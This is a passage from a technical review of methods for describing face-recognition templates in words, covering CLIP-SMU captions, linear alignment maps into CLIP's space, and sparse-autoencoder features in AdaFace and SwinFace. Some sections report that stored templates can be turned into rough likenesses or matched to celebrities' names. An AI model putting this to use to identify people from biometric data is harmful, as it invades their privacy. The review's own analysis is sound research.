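| Eyeglasses | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
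| Average of all 20 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

For both recognisers, the probes scored higher than the text encoder on every attribute. On AdaFace's templates, the text encoder beat chance by an average of 0.09, less than a third of the probes' 0.30. On SwinFace's templates, it beat chance by 0.31, compared with 0.49 for the probes.

Fine-tuning with CLIP's own image encoder raised the scores of 15 attributes and lowered those of five. The score for "young" rose from 0.59 to 0.90 and "white" from 0.51 to 0.83, while "Asian" fell from 0.94 to 0.63. These results are more mixed than Manojlovska and colleagues suggest when they describe sex, age and race as the exceptions to the improvement.

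The score of 0.46 for "female" on AdaFace means that the text encoder ranked women slightly below men. With 15,000 test photographs, chance would rarely move the score of an uninformative ranking more than 0.01 from 0.5, so the reversal is probably real. Even so, inverting the ranking would give a score of only 0.54, which is of little use. The failure is surprising because recognising sex would have reduced the training loss substantially. Guessing among 64 captions gives a loss of 4.16. In a batch with equal numbers of men and women, ruling out the captions of the other sex halves the candidates and lowers the loss to 3.47.

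A similar failure occurs without a face recogniser. Fine-tuned CLIP scored 0.90 for "young" and 0.40 for "senior" on the same image vectors. Those vectors contain information about age, since reversing the ranking for "young" should have put many of the old people near the top. The text encoder produced a good direction for "young" but a bad one for "senior". A score near or below 0.5 can therefore result from the text encoder alone.

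SwinFace's probe for "brown eyes" scored 1.00, although the human evaluators confirmed that label for fewer than half of the photographs that had it. A probe that reproduces such labels almost perfectly must also reproduce their mistakes. It has learned the pattern that the FaceNet-based classifier followed, and only part of that pattern is related to eye colour.

### What the captions look like

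The scores compare photographs with one another, but writing a caption requires deciding whether each attribute applies to a single face. CLIP-SMU appears to include an attribute if adding it makes the caption more likely for that face. With untrained CLIP, almost every attribute made the caption more likely, so the captions contained many false attributes.

Manojlovska and colleagues show two sample faces, one of which is a smiling woman with brown hair, make-up and glasses. MAAD-Face lists 12 attributes for her. Untrained CLIP returned 21, including 11 of the 12, but also "bald", "5 o'clock shadow", and oval, square and round face shapes. The caption from AdaFace's template consisted of "man", "middle age" and "white", and only "white" matches the labels. SwinFace's template led to 12 attributes, eight of them correct. Even fine-tuned CLIP, which had the best average score of the text versions,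 wrongly listed a moustache and a goatee.

The other sample is an old man with grey hair, a tie and glasses. The AdaFace version labelled him "man", "young", "black", "rosy cheeks" and "shiny skin", and left out the glasses. The SwinFace version included the glasses and the tie but added lipstick and heavy make-up.

Untrained CLIP ranked photographs for "eyeglasses" well, with an AUC of 0.91, so its captions are too long largely because the threshold for including a phrase is too lenient. The threshold affects the captions but not the AUC. Any phrase about a face may fit a portrait better than no phrase at all. A more lenient threshold could also lengthen AdaFace's short captions, although its low AUC values suggest that many of the added words would be wrong.

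A caption for one face cannot show whether templates encode an attribute. Manojlovska and colleagues treat a high cosine as a sign that the template encodes the attribute and a low cosine as a sign that it does not, which confuses whether the template encodes the attribute with whether the face has it. For a face without glasses, a low score for "eyeglasses" is correct, and a template that reliably leads to it holds information about glasses.

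### Does AdaFace discard the attributes?

Manojlovska and colleagues infer from the low scores and short captions that AdaFace "abstracts away attribute information during the training process". They add that its templates should therefore be somewhat robust to changes in these attributes.

A text score well above chance is evidence that the templates contain the information, but a low score may only mean that the text encoder missed it. Each text vector defines one linear classifier on the templates, and a linear probe can in principle learn the same weights. If a good direction for glasses exists, the probe can find it directly, while the text encoder has to produce it from a phrase after training on a different task. The text encoder did miss a good deal. On AdaFace's templates, the probes scored 0.91 for a moustache, compared with 0.60 for the text, and 0.76 for lipstick, compared with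 0.51.

The better argument for the inference is that the probes themselves did worse on AdaFace than on SwinFace, averaging 0.80 compared with 0.99. This large difference suggests that a simple classifier can recover less from these AdaFace templates. Manojlovska and colleagues also say that AdaFace's probes commonly scored below even the text on SwinFace, but with the separate probes this was true for only 11 of the 20 attributes.

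Yet the AdaFace results look too low to be typical of recognisers trained on identity. Terhörst and colleagues predicted sex from ArcFace's templates with a balanced accuracy of 98.4% in their earlier survey, which implies an AUC of at least 0.96. AdaFace, whose training resembles ArcFace's, reached only 0.75 here. Poor labels cannot be the main reason, because the labels for sex are almost always right. They used photographs from other collections and a small neural network as their probe, and the filtered test set here may be unusually hard, but SwinFace's probe scored 1.00 for sex.

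The way the pictures were prepared may have caused the low probe scores. A recogniser works best on faces with the same cropping, alignment and colour channel order as its training images, and a mismatch would damage its templates. Manojlovska and colleagues report no match scores or error rates for AdaFace on their photographs, which would have shown whether the templates were damaged. Without them, the low probe scores could reflect either AdaFace's training or the conditions of this experiment.

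Later work from the same laboratory also counts against the idea that AdaFace discards attributes. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) broke templates down into sparse features, which are learned directions that are each active for only some faces. The study compared the 1,024 photographs with the highest CLIP scores for baldness with the 1,024 with the lowest. In each of two AdaFace recognisers, a single feature was active more often among the bald faces, by 72 and 79 percentage points respectively. In a Swin transformer, the type of network on which SwinFace is built, the largest gap for any feature was 59 points after training on identity alone. These extreme cases are easier to separate than ordinary faces, but baldness was at least as clear in AdaFace's templates as in the plain Swin network's.

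The suggested robustness would need a separate test in any case, because an attribute can be hard to predict from a template and still shift the match score, for example if it moves different people's templates in different directions. The test would compare match scores for photographs of the same person with and without glasses.

### SwinFace learned attributes as well as identities

In *SwinFace*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained a Swin transformer on 5.8 million photographs with identity labels. They then trained it further on data for identity, facial expression, age and the 40 CelebA attributes at the same time. The tasks share one main network. A recognition branch on top of it outputs the template of 512 numbers, and 11 other branches handle 42 tasks, such as detecting smiles and estimating age. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the task losses.

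The attribute branches can draw on four levels of the shared network, so the template doesn't have to encode the attributes. But one of those levels is the top one, from which the recognition branch computes the template, so training on glasses and beards changes the same weights that produce the template. The resulting templates are therefore probably easier to describe than those of a network trained only on identity labels.

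Of the 20 attributes in the CLIP-SMU test, 13 are among the labels SwinFace was trained on, counting "female" as the opposite of "male". Two more, "middle-aged" and "senior", are covered by its age task. The other five are new: three race labels, "round face" and "brown eyes". The text encoder for SwinFace scored 0.80 on average for these five and 0.83 for the 13, so the advantage is not confined to attributes with labels. Training on many facial tasks may lead the network to preserve more detail, or a Swin transformer may suit linear classifiers better even without that training.

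The extra tasks did not harm recognition. Qin and colleagues compared SwinFace with a plain Swin transformer on IJB-C, a collection with difficult poses and lighting. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, SwinFace rejected 3.3% of same-person comparisons and the plain network rejected 4.3%, although SwinFace was also trained for longer. Manojlovska and colleagues reach the same conclusion, but they cite SwinFace's results on two collections that test expression and age rather than recognition.

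Comparing SwinFace with AdaFace cannot isolate the effect of attribute training, because the two also differ in architecture and training data. The network that Qin and colleagues had before they added the other tasks would be a better control. If its templates were as easy to describe as SwinFace's, the architecture or the identity data would be responsible. If they were as hard to describe as AdaFace's, SwinFace's clear descriptions would be due to the added tasks, and would be poor evidence about ordinary recognisers, most of which learn from identity labels alone.

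### What a phrase adds to a probe

CLIP-SMU shows that words can pick out information in a frozen recogniser's templates. The text encoder never receives a photograph, and the people in the test do not appear in the training data, so a score of 0.68 for "eyeglasses" on AdaFace must come from something in the templates that correlates with the label. However, the probe uses the same set of labels and scores 0.82, which is stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

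The text encoder could still be useful for attributes without labels. One encoder accepts any phrase, including "a scar on the chin" or "freckles", whereas a probe would need new training examples for each. Manojlovska and colleagues did not test this, since all 20 of their attributes are among the 47 used in the captions. Fine-tuning on such a small vocabulary may have made the encoder worse at representing other words. Todorov and colleagues list CLIP-SMU among the methods with an open vocabulary, but they also describe it as working with predefined attribute descriptions. The second description fits the evidence better, because the experiments give no reason to trust the results for phrases outside the 47 attributes.

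Todorov and colleagues also note that CLIP-SMU includes no validation by intervention. Nobody moved a template along a text direction to see whether the decoded face gained glasses or whether the match score changed. The experiments therefore provide evidence about what information the templates contain, but not about whether any match depends on that information.

The laboratory's publication list on the topic includes the 2025 paper by Manojlovska and colleagues but no direct sequel. Two of its authors, Vitomir Štruc and Klemen Grm, later worked on SCOUT, which uses CLIP to score photographs without retraining the text encoder. Rubab and colleagues also left CLIP's text encoder unchanged and instead mapped templates from AdaFace and other recognisers into CLIP's space.

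## Can templates be translated into CLIP's space without retraining anything?

In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab and colleagues translate templates into CLIP's space with a single matrix, the alignment map, without retraining either model. Fitting the matrix requires photographs but no attribute labels or captions, so nobody has to choose a list of attributes in advance.

### Why one matrix might be enough

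The idea comes from research on ordinary image classifiers. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, passed ImageNet pictures through CLIP's image encoder and another vision model, then fitted a function that predicts the CLIP vector from the other model's vector. They limited the function to a matrix multiplication and an added constant because a more flexible one might change the meaning of its input. They could then classify the translated vectors by comparing them with CLIP's vectors for phrases. With this method, some models trained on ImageNet pictures without labels sorted images into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy.

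Most of the models did only slightly better than chance on handwritten digits and house numbers. Training on ImageNet does little to teach a model to tell a 3 from an 8, and translation into CLIP's space did not add that ability. CLIP's own vectors did better but were also weak at this task.

Face recognisers are related to each other in a similar way. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, used templates from one recogniser to search for the same people among templates from another. With frontal photographs from CFP, searching AdaFace templates with untranslated ArcFace templates ranked the right person first 0.6% of the time. A linear map fitted on other people raised this to 97.6%, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections reached 98.5%. These two recognisers therefore arrange faces almost identically and differ mainly in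 orientation, which their training leaves arbitrary. Pairs of general-purpose models, such as CLIP and the similar model ALIGN, averaged 72.7% on the same photographs.

Rubab and colleagues explain this geometrically. Faces vary in a limited number of ways, such as pose, expression and lighting, so each model's vectors lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small enough patch of a curved surface is almost flat, and a matrix can map one flat patch onto another. Consistent with this, maps with quadratic terms and small neural networks performed only slightly better than linear ones. However, that comparison tested finding the same person, and the results might differ for attributes such as beards or glasses.

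### How the map works

For each training photograph *i*, let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the template and *c<sub>i</sub>* the vector from CLIP's image encoder, both written as rows. Rubab and colleagues find the matrix that minimises the total squared error and use it to translate new templates:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\sum_i\left\|(a_i-\mu_a)W-(c_i-\mu_c)\right\|^2,\qquad \tilde c=(a-\mu_a)W^*+\mu_c$$

μ<sub>a</sub> and μ<sub>c</sub> are the averages of the training templates and the training CLIP vectors. Subtracting them, which is called centring, means the matrix only has to account for how faces differ from the average face. Adding μ<sub>c</sub> at the end moves the result to the region where CLIP's vectors for faces lie. The calculation takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor.

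A two-dimensional case shows the steps. Suppose that three photographs give these centred vectors:

| Photograph | Template | CLIP vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−1, −2) |

The first two rows determine the matrix, and the third agrees with it:

$$W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A new centred template (2, 1) is twice the first template plus the second, so its translation is twice (0, 2) plus (1, 0), which is (1, 4). If the text vector for "eyeglasses" is (0, 1) and the one for "beard" is (1, 0), the cosines are 4/√17 = 0.97 and 1/√17 = 0.24, so "eyeglasses" fits this template much better. With thousands of real photographs and 512 dimensions, no matrix fits every pair exactly, and the least-squares solution is the one that minimises the total squared error.

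One can also translate the phrase into template space. Multiplying the matrix by the text vector for "eyeglasses" gives the direction (2, 0), and for "beard" it gives (0, 1). The products of these directions with the template (2, 1) are 4 and 1, as before. Each phrase becomes a list of weights on the template's entries, just as in a probe or in CLIP-SMU. For a least-squares map, these are the weights that a linear regression would find if it were trained to predict, from the template, how strongly CLIP's image vector points along the text vector. In effect, CLIP labels the training photographs for every possible phrase at once. For "eyeglasses", the map measures how well a template predicts CLIP's score for "eyeglasses", including any mistakes in that score that correlate with something in the template.

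Translated templates need one more correction before they are compared with phrases, because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in separate cones with a constant offset between them (*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, 2026). Rubab and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting the average translated template from each translated template, and the average text vector from each text vector. The direction for "eyeglasses" then represents how that phrase differs from the other phrases in the list, so the choice of list affects the scores.

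### Searching templates with phrases

The main test uses a phrase to search a collection of templates for matching faces. Rubab and colleagues wrote nine queries for UTKFace, a set of photographs labelled with age, gender and ethnicity, and 22 for CelebA. Six of the CelebA queries combine several attributes, such as "a smiling young woman with blond hair", and a face counts as correct only if it has all of them. They fitted the map on 70% of each collection and searched the rest. For CelebA, nobody in the test set also appeared in the fitting set. UTKFace has no identity labels, so the same person could appear in both, but a second split that grouped similar faces to make this unlikely changed the scores by at most 0.03.

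The score is mean average precision (mAP). If the correct faces for a query appear in positions 1, 3 and 6 of the ranking, the precision at those positions is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. The mAP is the mean of this value over all queries. These are the results with CLIP's text encoder:

| Vectors searched | UTKFace | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own image vectors | 0.767 | 0.555 |
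| AdaFace-ViT templates, aligned | 0.765 | 0.542 |
| KPRPE templates, aligned | 0.759 | 0.516 |
| ArcFace templates, aligned | 0.733 | 0.457 |
| AdaFace templates, aligned | 0.722 | 0.514 |
| Templates with a random matrix | 0.289 | 0.202 |

ArcFace and AdaFace are convolutional networks here. AdaFace-ViT is a vision transformer trained with AdaFace's loss. Vision transformers process an image as a grid of patches. KPRPE is a vision transformer that also uses the positions of facial landmarks.

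The random matrix has the same shape as the fitted one and goes through the same centring. It scores at chance, so the success of the aligned templates must come from the fitted weights. On both collections, AdaFace closes about 90% of the gap in score between the random matrix and CLIP's own image vectors. With the text encoders of MetaCLIP and SigLIP, some aligned templates scored higher than the same model's image vectors. On UTKFace with MetaCLIP, AdaFace-ViT reached 0.809 and the image vectors 0.795. Rubab and colleagues suggest that this happens because a recogniser discards background that would otherwise mislead the search. The scores are averages over all queries, so they don't show how well the search works for any one attribute, such as eyeglasses.

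The random matrix cannot rule out indirect cues, such as using age to predict glasses. Suppose a template records only whether a person is old or young, half the people in the collection are old, and 40% of the old and 10% of the young wear glasses. The best prediction of CLIP's "eyeglasses" score from that template is then higher for every old face than for any young one. Searching for "eyeglasses" returns the old people first, with an average precision of about 0.38, compared with 0.25 for a random order.

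A map that depends on such correlations should do worse on photographs where the correlations differ. Rubab and colleagues fitted maps on CelebA and used them, unchanged, to search UTKFace:

| Templates | Map fitted on UTKFace | Map fitted on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| KPRPE | 0.761 | 0.610 |
| AdaFace-ViT | 0.765 | 0.583 |
| AdaFace | 0.723 | 0.415 |
| ArcFace | 0.734 | 0.365 |

KPRPE kept about two thirds of its lead over chance (0.279), but ArcFace kept only a fifth. Correlations specific to CelebA could explain part of the loss, as could differences in how the two collections frame the face, which affect the templates and CLIP's vectors differently. Rubab and colleagues attribute the loss more generally to a wide gap between the two collections.

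Maps between two recognisers transfer much better to new photographs. In the compatibility study, maps fitted on CFP ranked the right person first in 95.2% of searches on LFW, averaged over pairs of recognisers. For pairs of general-purpose models the figure was 39.2%. The relation between two recognisers is therefore fairly stable across photographs, whereas a map between a convolutional recogniser and CLIP depends a good deal on the photographs used to fit it. If two maps give different descriptions of the same ArcFace template, at least one description partly reflects the photographs used to fit its map, since the recogniser has not changed.

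### Drawing a face and naming it

Because the translated vector lies in CLIP's space, other software built for CLIP's vectors can also use it. Two image generators, Kandinsky 2.2 and Stable unCLIP, turn CLIP image vectors into pictures. Rubab and colleagues fitted maps to the larger CLIP encoders these generators use, then gave the generators translated templates of 150 people from CFP who were not in the training set. They used CLIP to compare seven attributes, including gender, glasses, beard and baldness, in the original photograph and the generated picture. The pictures matched the originals on 76% to 83% of the attributes, compared with 83% to 87% when the generators used CLIP's own vectors. With untranslated or randomly translated templates, the match was 58% to 63%, about the same as for two unrelated faces.

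The pictures made with a random matrix show a plausible face, but nearly the same one each time. This is probably because the last step of the translation adds the average CLIP vector for faces, which is enough to produce a generic portrait. A realistic picture is therefore not evidence that the method has recovered any information from the template. Using CLIP to judge the attributes is another weakness, because the generators also depend on CLIP encoders and may share its mistakes. A separate vision model, DINOv2, ranked the pictures in the same order, with an average similarity to the original photograph of 0.68 for CLIP's own vectors, 0.54 to 0.59 for aligned templates and 0.38 to 0.42 for the random matrix.

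The generated faces matched the original photographs too poorly to pass as the same person. Their average match scores were at most about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person. Faces generated from CLIP's own vectors scored only slightly higher, up to 0.17, so the generators are the main limit. The results still matter for privacy, because anyone with a stored template and public software could generate a likeness with roughly the right age, hair and expression.

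Rubab and colleagues also used the text encoder to put names to templates. They encoded the names of the 500 celebrities in CFP with prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the name, and chose the name closest to each translated template. The people tested had not been used to fit the map. By chance, the first choice would be right 0.2% of the time:

| Vectors | First choice correct | Correct name in top ten |
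|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own image vectors | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| AdaFace-ViT, aligned | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| KPRPE, aligned | 61.0% | 91.6% |
| AdaFace, aligned | 17.0% | 52.3% |
| ArcFace, aligned | 16.7% | 54.1% |

The names must come from CLIP, because the recogniser learned from numbered identities. CLIP learned to associate faces with names from captions on the web, and the translated template is close enough to CLIP's vectors for the same person to be matched to the right name. Accuracy therefore depends on how often someone appears online. Rubab and colleagues estimated this roughly by counting each person's photographs in LFW, which come from news articles. KPRPE templates led to the right name in 11.6% of cases for people with one photograph and 95.2% for people with more than 50. With CLIP's own vectors, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 87.1%. LFW has just over two photographs per person on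 average, so the highest group contains few people.

Picking the best name from a list is easier than deciding whether any name on it is right. In another test, the list included only half of the people, and Rubab and colleagues set a threshold so that 1% of the faces of unlisted people received a name. With AdaFace-ViT templates, 25.9% of the faces of listed people then received the correct name, compared with 55.5% with CLIP's own vectors. CLIP-SMU's captions had a similar problem, since a good ranking does not provide a good threshold for a single face.

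### Convolutional networks and transformers

The two transformers led to the correct name more than three times as often as the two convolutional networks. Since the recognisers also differed in their training data, Rubab and colleagues added a convolutional network trained with AdaFace's loss on the same photographs as AdaFace-ViT. It reached 24.7%, compared with 63.0% for the transformer, so the type of network accounts for most of the gap.

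Convolutional templates do not necessarily hold less information about identity. ArcFace and AdaFace are accurate recognisers, and almost every search across their templates finds the right person once a matrix has aligned them. The versions of CLIP, MetaCLIP and SigLIP in this experiment are all transformers, and Rubab and colleagues suggest that a linear map preserves more information about identity between two transformers than between a convolutional network and a transformer. They did not test this with a convolutional target, although convolutional versions of CLIP exist. Another possible explanation is that CLIP recognises celebrities partly by hairstyle or setting, and the transformer recognisers retain more of these cues.

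Rubab and colleagues describe the four recognisers as nearly interchangeable for attributes but not for names. That fits the UTKFace results, where the scores range from 0.722 to 0.765. The gap is wider on CelebA, where ArcFace covers 72% of the distance from chance to CLIP's own vectors and AdaFace-ViT covers 96%. The choice of recogniser therefore affects the descriptions too, though less than it affects the names.

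### Two different results for AdaFace

Manojlovska and colleagues concluded from CLIP-SMU's low scores that AdaFace removes information about attributes during training. With the alignment map, phrases find the right AdaFace templates almost as well as they find CLIP's own image vectors. The two experiments differ in almost everything except the name of the recogniser:

| | CLIP-SMU | Alignment map (CelebA) |
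|---|---|---|
| CLIP's text encoder | Retrained | Unchanged |
| Training material | About 260,000 photographs, one for each distinct caption | 28,031 photographs without captions |
| Test photographs | From VGGFace2, one for each distinct caption | From CelebA, with no caption filter |
| Labels used for scoring | From classifiers that read FaceNet templates | CelebA's own |
| Queries | 20 single attributes | 16 single attributes and 6 combinations |
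| Result for AdaFace | AUC of 0.59 | mAP of 0.514 |

The two results cannot be compared directly. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 for any attribute, while a random ranking gives an mAP of about the share of faces that match, which is about 0.2 for the CelebA queries. If one face in 100 matches and the search ranks it 11th, the AUC is 0.90, because the face ranks above 89 of the 99 others, but the average precision is only 0.09. An AUC of 0.59 is slightly better than chance, while an mAP of 0.514 is much better than chance for these queries.

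Nobody has tested which of the differences is responsible. One possible cause is retraining the text encoder on only 47 attributes arranged in long captions. A narrow training target made Moayeri and colleagues' map less general. When they trained it to classify ImageNet pictures instead of reproducing CLIP's vectors, it did about 5% better on related tasks but 11% worse on unrelated ones. The caption filter may also be responsible, because it probably distorted both the training and the test data.

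The ordinary probes, which used no text, also did poorly on AdaFace, with an average AUC of 0.80. The retraining cannot explain this, but the unusual test faces or the preparation of the pictures could. Manojlovska and colleagues aligned the faces with general detection software, shrank them to 112 by 112 pixels and converted them to RGB colour order, which may not match the pictures their AdaFace model was trained on. The two groups may also have used different versions of AdaFace, since several are available, trained on different data.

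A simple experiment would narrow this down: fit an alignment map to the AdaFace templates from the CLIP-SMU experiment and calculate the AUC for the same 20 attributes. If the scores came close to the probes' 0.80, the retrained text encoder would be the cause of the gap between 0.59 and 0.80. If they stayed near 0.59, the cause would more likely be the templates or the test faces. Repeating the probes on correctly prepared pictures would then distinguish between those two.

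For now, the alignment results are strong evidence against the claim that AdaFace discards attributes in general. On CelebA, AdaFace scored higher than ArcFace. But Rubab and colleagues did not include SwinFace or any other recogniser trained on attributes, so AdaFace's templates may still contain less information about attributes than SwinFace's do.

### What a linear map can and cannot reveal

The translation is a fixed function of the template, so it adds no information about the person. Two photographs with identical templates get identical translations, however different their CLIP vectors are. If the template contained no information about glasses, directly or through a related trait, the translation could not reveal them.

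CLIP has learned from web captions how people use words such as "professor" or "criminal", and a search for such a word would rank face templates. The ranking would depend on features in the templates, perhaps age, glasses or a beard, but the link between those features and the word would come from CLIP. The recogniser has no concept of a professor, just as it does not hold the celebrities' names. A description therefore combines information from the template with associations from CLIP, and the similarity score does not separate them.

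A linear map also misses information that the template encodes non-linearly. Suppose that on one axis of the template, faces without glasses lie at 0, while half of those with glasses lie at +1 and half at −1. Both groups average 0, so no weight on that axis can separate them, although the rule "far from 0 means glasses" would do so perfectly. The low naming scores for convolutional networks may reflect this kind of loss. Rubab and colleagues leave non-linear maps to future work because they wanted one method that could be fitted to any recogniser in seconds. A more flexible map could also rely more on correlations in its training photographs.

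The map also changes the distances that matching depends on. A rotation would preserve all cosines, but an unrestricted matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others. In the worked example, the centred templates (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, while their translations, (0, 2) and (1, 2), have a cosine of 0.89. Two faces that are close in CLIP's space may therefore be further apart in the recogniser's, and a feature that is prominent after translation may hardly affect the match score.

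The same problem has come up with image classifiers. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give the example of a picture that a classifier labels "cat". Text-To-Concept explains the prediction with the word "cushions", which are prominent in the picture but irrelevant to the decision. Yamauchi and colleagues keep the linear map, but they find the units that contributed most to the prediction, generate an image that strongly activates those units, and translate the classifier's vector for that image instead. For the same cat, this gives "whisker spots". *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) also keeps the linear map, and scores each phrase by how much a small step in the phrase's direction would change the prediction.

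Both methods explain the score for a named category. A face recogniser has no such score, and its equivalent would be the match score between two templates. Rubab and colleagues searched, drew and named individual templates, but did not measure whether moving a template along the "eyeglasses" direction changes its match score with another face.

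## Can language name the separate features inside a template?

The alignment map gives a direction for any phrase, even if the templates contain no separate feature that matches it. Researchers at the University of Ljubljana instead find the features first and then look for words that fit them. To find the features, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each template as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

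### Why one entry mixes several attributes

A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions that are all perpendicular to each other, but many thousands that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in it have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have entries. Each feature is then spread across many entries, each of which contributes to many features. *ESSI* (2026) describes the result in neural networks generally, where a single unit usually responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

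Suppose a template with only two entries has to record three attributes. It could use the direction (1, 0) for beards, (−0.5, 0.87) for glasses and (−0.5, −0.87) for hats, which are 120 degrees apart. The first entry would be −0.5 both for a face with only glasses and for a face with only a hat, so neither "glasses" nor "hat" would correctly name that entry.

A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover the three attributes from the two numbers. Its encoder takes the dot product of the template with each direction in the dictionary. For the face with glasses, the results are −0.5 for beard, 1 for glasses and −0.5 for hat. The encoder keeps the largest value and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies the glasses direction by 1, which gives back the original template. The method works only when few attributes are present at once. If a face had all three at equal strength, the directions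 would cancel out and the template would be (0, 0).

A real autoencoder has to learn the directions from the templates alone. It approximates a template *x* by

$$\hat x=b+\sum_n z_n d_n$$

where *d<sub>n</sub>* is the dictionary vector of feature *n*, *z<sub>n</sub>* is its activation and *b* is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction while keeping most activations at zero. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) states the general task as finding the dictionary that allows the sparsest description of the data with the least error. Older autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations, which also makes the useful activations too small. Newer ones avoid this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations. The technique became popular for studying language models, and others have since applied it to image models, such as the aircraft classifier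 in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

The training does not reward features for corresponding to words. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that sparse features can still mix several concepts or duplicate one another. The features can also differ between training runs, and *Position* (2025) argues that research on sparse autoencoders should prioritize consistency.

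### Features that people named by hand

In *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rot and Grm (2024) applied the method to face templates. They interpreted a feature by looking at the photographs that activated it most. In *FaceMINT* (2025), Rot, Jutreša and colleagues extended this to four kinds of autoencoder and to templates from AdaFace and SwinFace. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million face photographs.

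They sampled 200 features from each autoencoder, all active in between 0.001% and 0.1% of the photographs (roughly 170 to 17,000). Rarer features had too few photographs to interpret, unless they responded to a single person, and features active in over 10% of the photographs seldom showed any pattern. For each feature, two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the photographs that activated it most strongly, and accepted a name only if they agreed on it.

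For AdaFace, the names included "infants", "caricatures, comics", "baseball caps", "bald white men" and "bindi", the dot that many Indian women wear on the forehead. For SwinFace, they included "eyeglasses", "squinting", "red cheeks" and "mouth obstructed". Rot and colleagues present 16 named features in all. They say that relatively few features had an obvious meaning, but they don't report what share of the sampled features they could name.

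To test the names, the researchers showed the pictures for 11 of the features to 89 people, mostly without expertise in biometrics, and asked them to describe in their own words what the pictures had in common. At least 95% described the same thing as the examiners for infants, caricatures, bald white men, bearded older men, young Asian men and obstructed mouths. Agreement was 89% for the bindi and 60% for "overweight", but only 25% for squinting, 19% for red cheeks and 17% for large foreheads. The last three names may describe what the two examiners expected to see, or a pattern that untrained people miss.

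A feature can also depend on who is in the pictures. The 256 pictures that activate the "bindi" feature most strongly show only 41 people, and one person appears in 92 of those pictures. The pictures for "older men, beards" show 65 people, one of whom appears in 77 pictures. By comparison, the sets of pictures that activated a feature least showed 196 people on average. Rot and colleagues conclude that the named features are only slightly more tied to identity than a random selection would be. This fits "bald white men", whose pictures show 246 people, but not "bindi", which could partly represent a few frequently photographed women.

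### Removing the beard from the photograph

Rot and colleagues also edited photographs to remove the named attribute, or to add hair in the case of baldness, and ran the recogniser again. They used 62 photographs for the bindi and 16 for each of the other attributes:

| Feature | Activation before | Activation after | Similarity of the two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older men, beards | 1.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
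| Baseball caps | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Bindi | 1.73 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Bald white men | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.88 |

The features respond to the attributes in their names when photographs are edited. This is better evidence than a collection of similar pictures, because each edit leaves the person and most of the photograph unchanged. It doesn't confirm every part of a name, though. Removing a beard switched off the feature named "older men, beards", but nobody changed the men's age or sex to see whether those matter too.

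The number of active features hardly changed, typically from 942 to 941 for AdaFace. Rot and colleagues infer that the edit switched off only the named feature and left the others active. The count does not establish this, because other features could have switched on and off in equal numbers or changed in strength. Many seem to have changed. The bindi feature's activation of 1.73 is close to the average for the 941 or so active features, so losing it alone would barely move a template if the dictionary vectors have similar lengths. But the templates moved a long way, to an average similarity of 0.58. Traces of the editing and other features that respond to the same dot may have contributed.

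A description with 941 active features is also hardly sparse, since the template has only 512 entries. The other autoencoders for AdaFace used 342 to 445 active features, and those for SwinFace used 200 to 301. Each name therefore describes only a small part of the template.

Rot and colleagues found AdaFace much easier to interpret than SwinFace, the reverse of CLIP-SMU's results. Part of their evidence comes from generating an image from scratch and adjusting it until it activates a feature as strongly as possible. This failed for about 20% of the sampled AdaFace features and 75% of the SwinFace ones. They suggest that the method works better on convolutional networks. If so, the difference may be due more to the method than to the templates. CLIP-SMU's scores don't depend on generated images or on a single feature for each attribute.

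### From a word to a feature

There are too many features (65,536) to inspect by hand, so SCOUT, the method of Todorov and colleagues, starts from a word and uses CLIP to search for a feature that fits it. Its four stages are decomposing the templates, finding a feature, drawing it and testing it by changing templates.

To decompose the templates, Todorov and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder with 8,192 features on Glint360K templates from each of four face recognisers. Two recognisers used AdaFace's loss, one with a convolutional network and the other with a vision transformer. The third was a convolutional ArcFace model, and the fourth was a small Swin transformer trained with CosFace's loss. During training, the number of active features is limited to an average of 32 per template across each batch, so one face can use more than 32 if others use fewer. After training, a feature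 counts as active if it exceeds a fixed threshold τ.

In the second stage, the user describes a concept *c* with three phrases for it and three against it. For "bald", the phrases in favour were "bald person", "hairless head" and "visible scalp", and those against were "thick hair", "voluminous hair" and "hair parting". CLIP gives each photograph a confidence score *s<sub>c</sub>* between 0 and 1. The 1,024 highest-scoring photographs form the positive set and the 1,024 lowest the negative set. If feature *n* is active in a share *r<sub>n</sub>*<sup>+</sup> of the positive set and *r<sub>n</sub>*<sup>−</sup> of the negative set, its selectivity is

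$$S_n(c)=r_n^+(c)-r_n^-(c)$$

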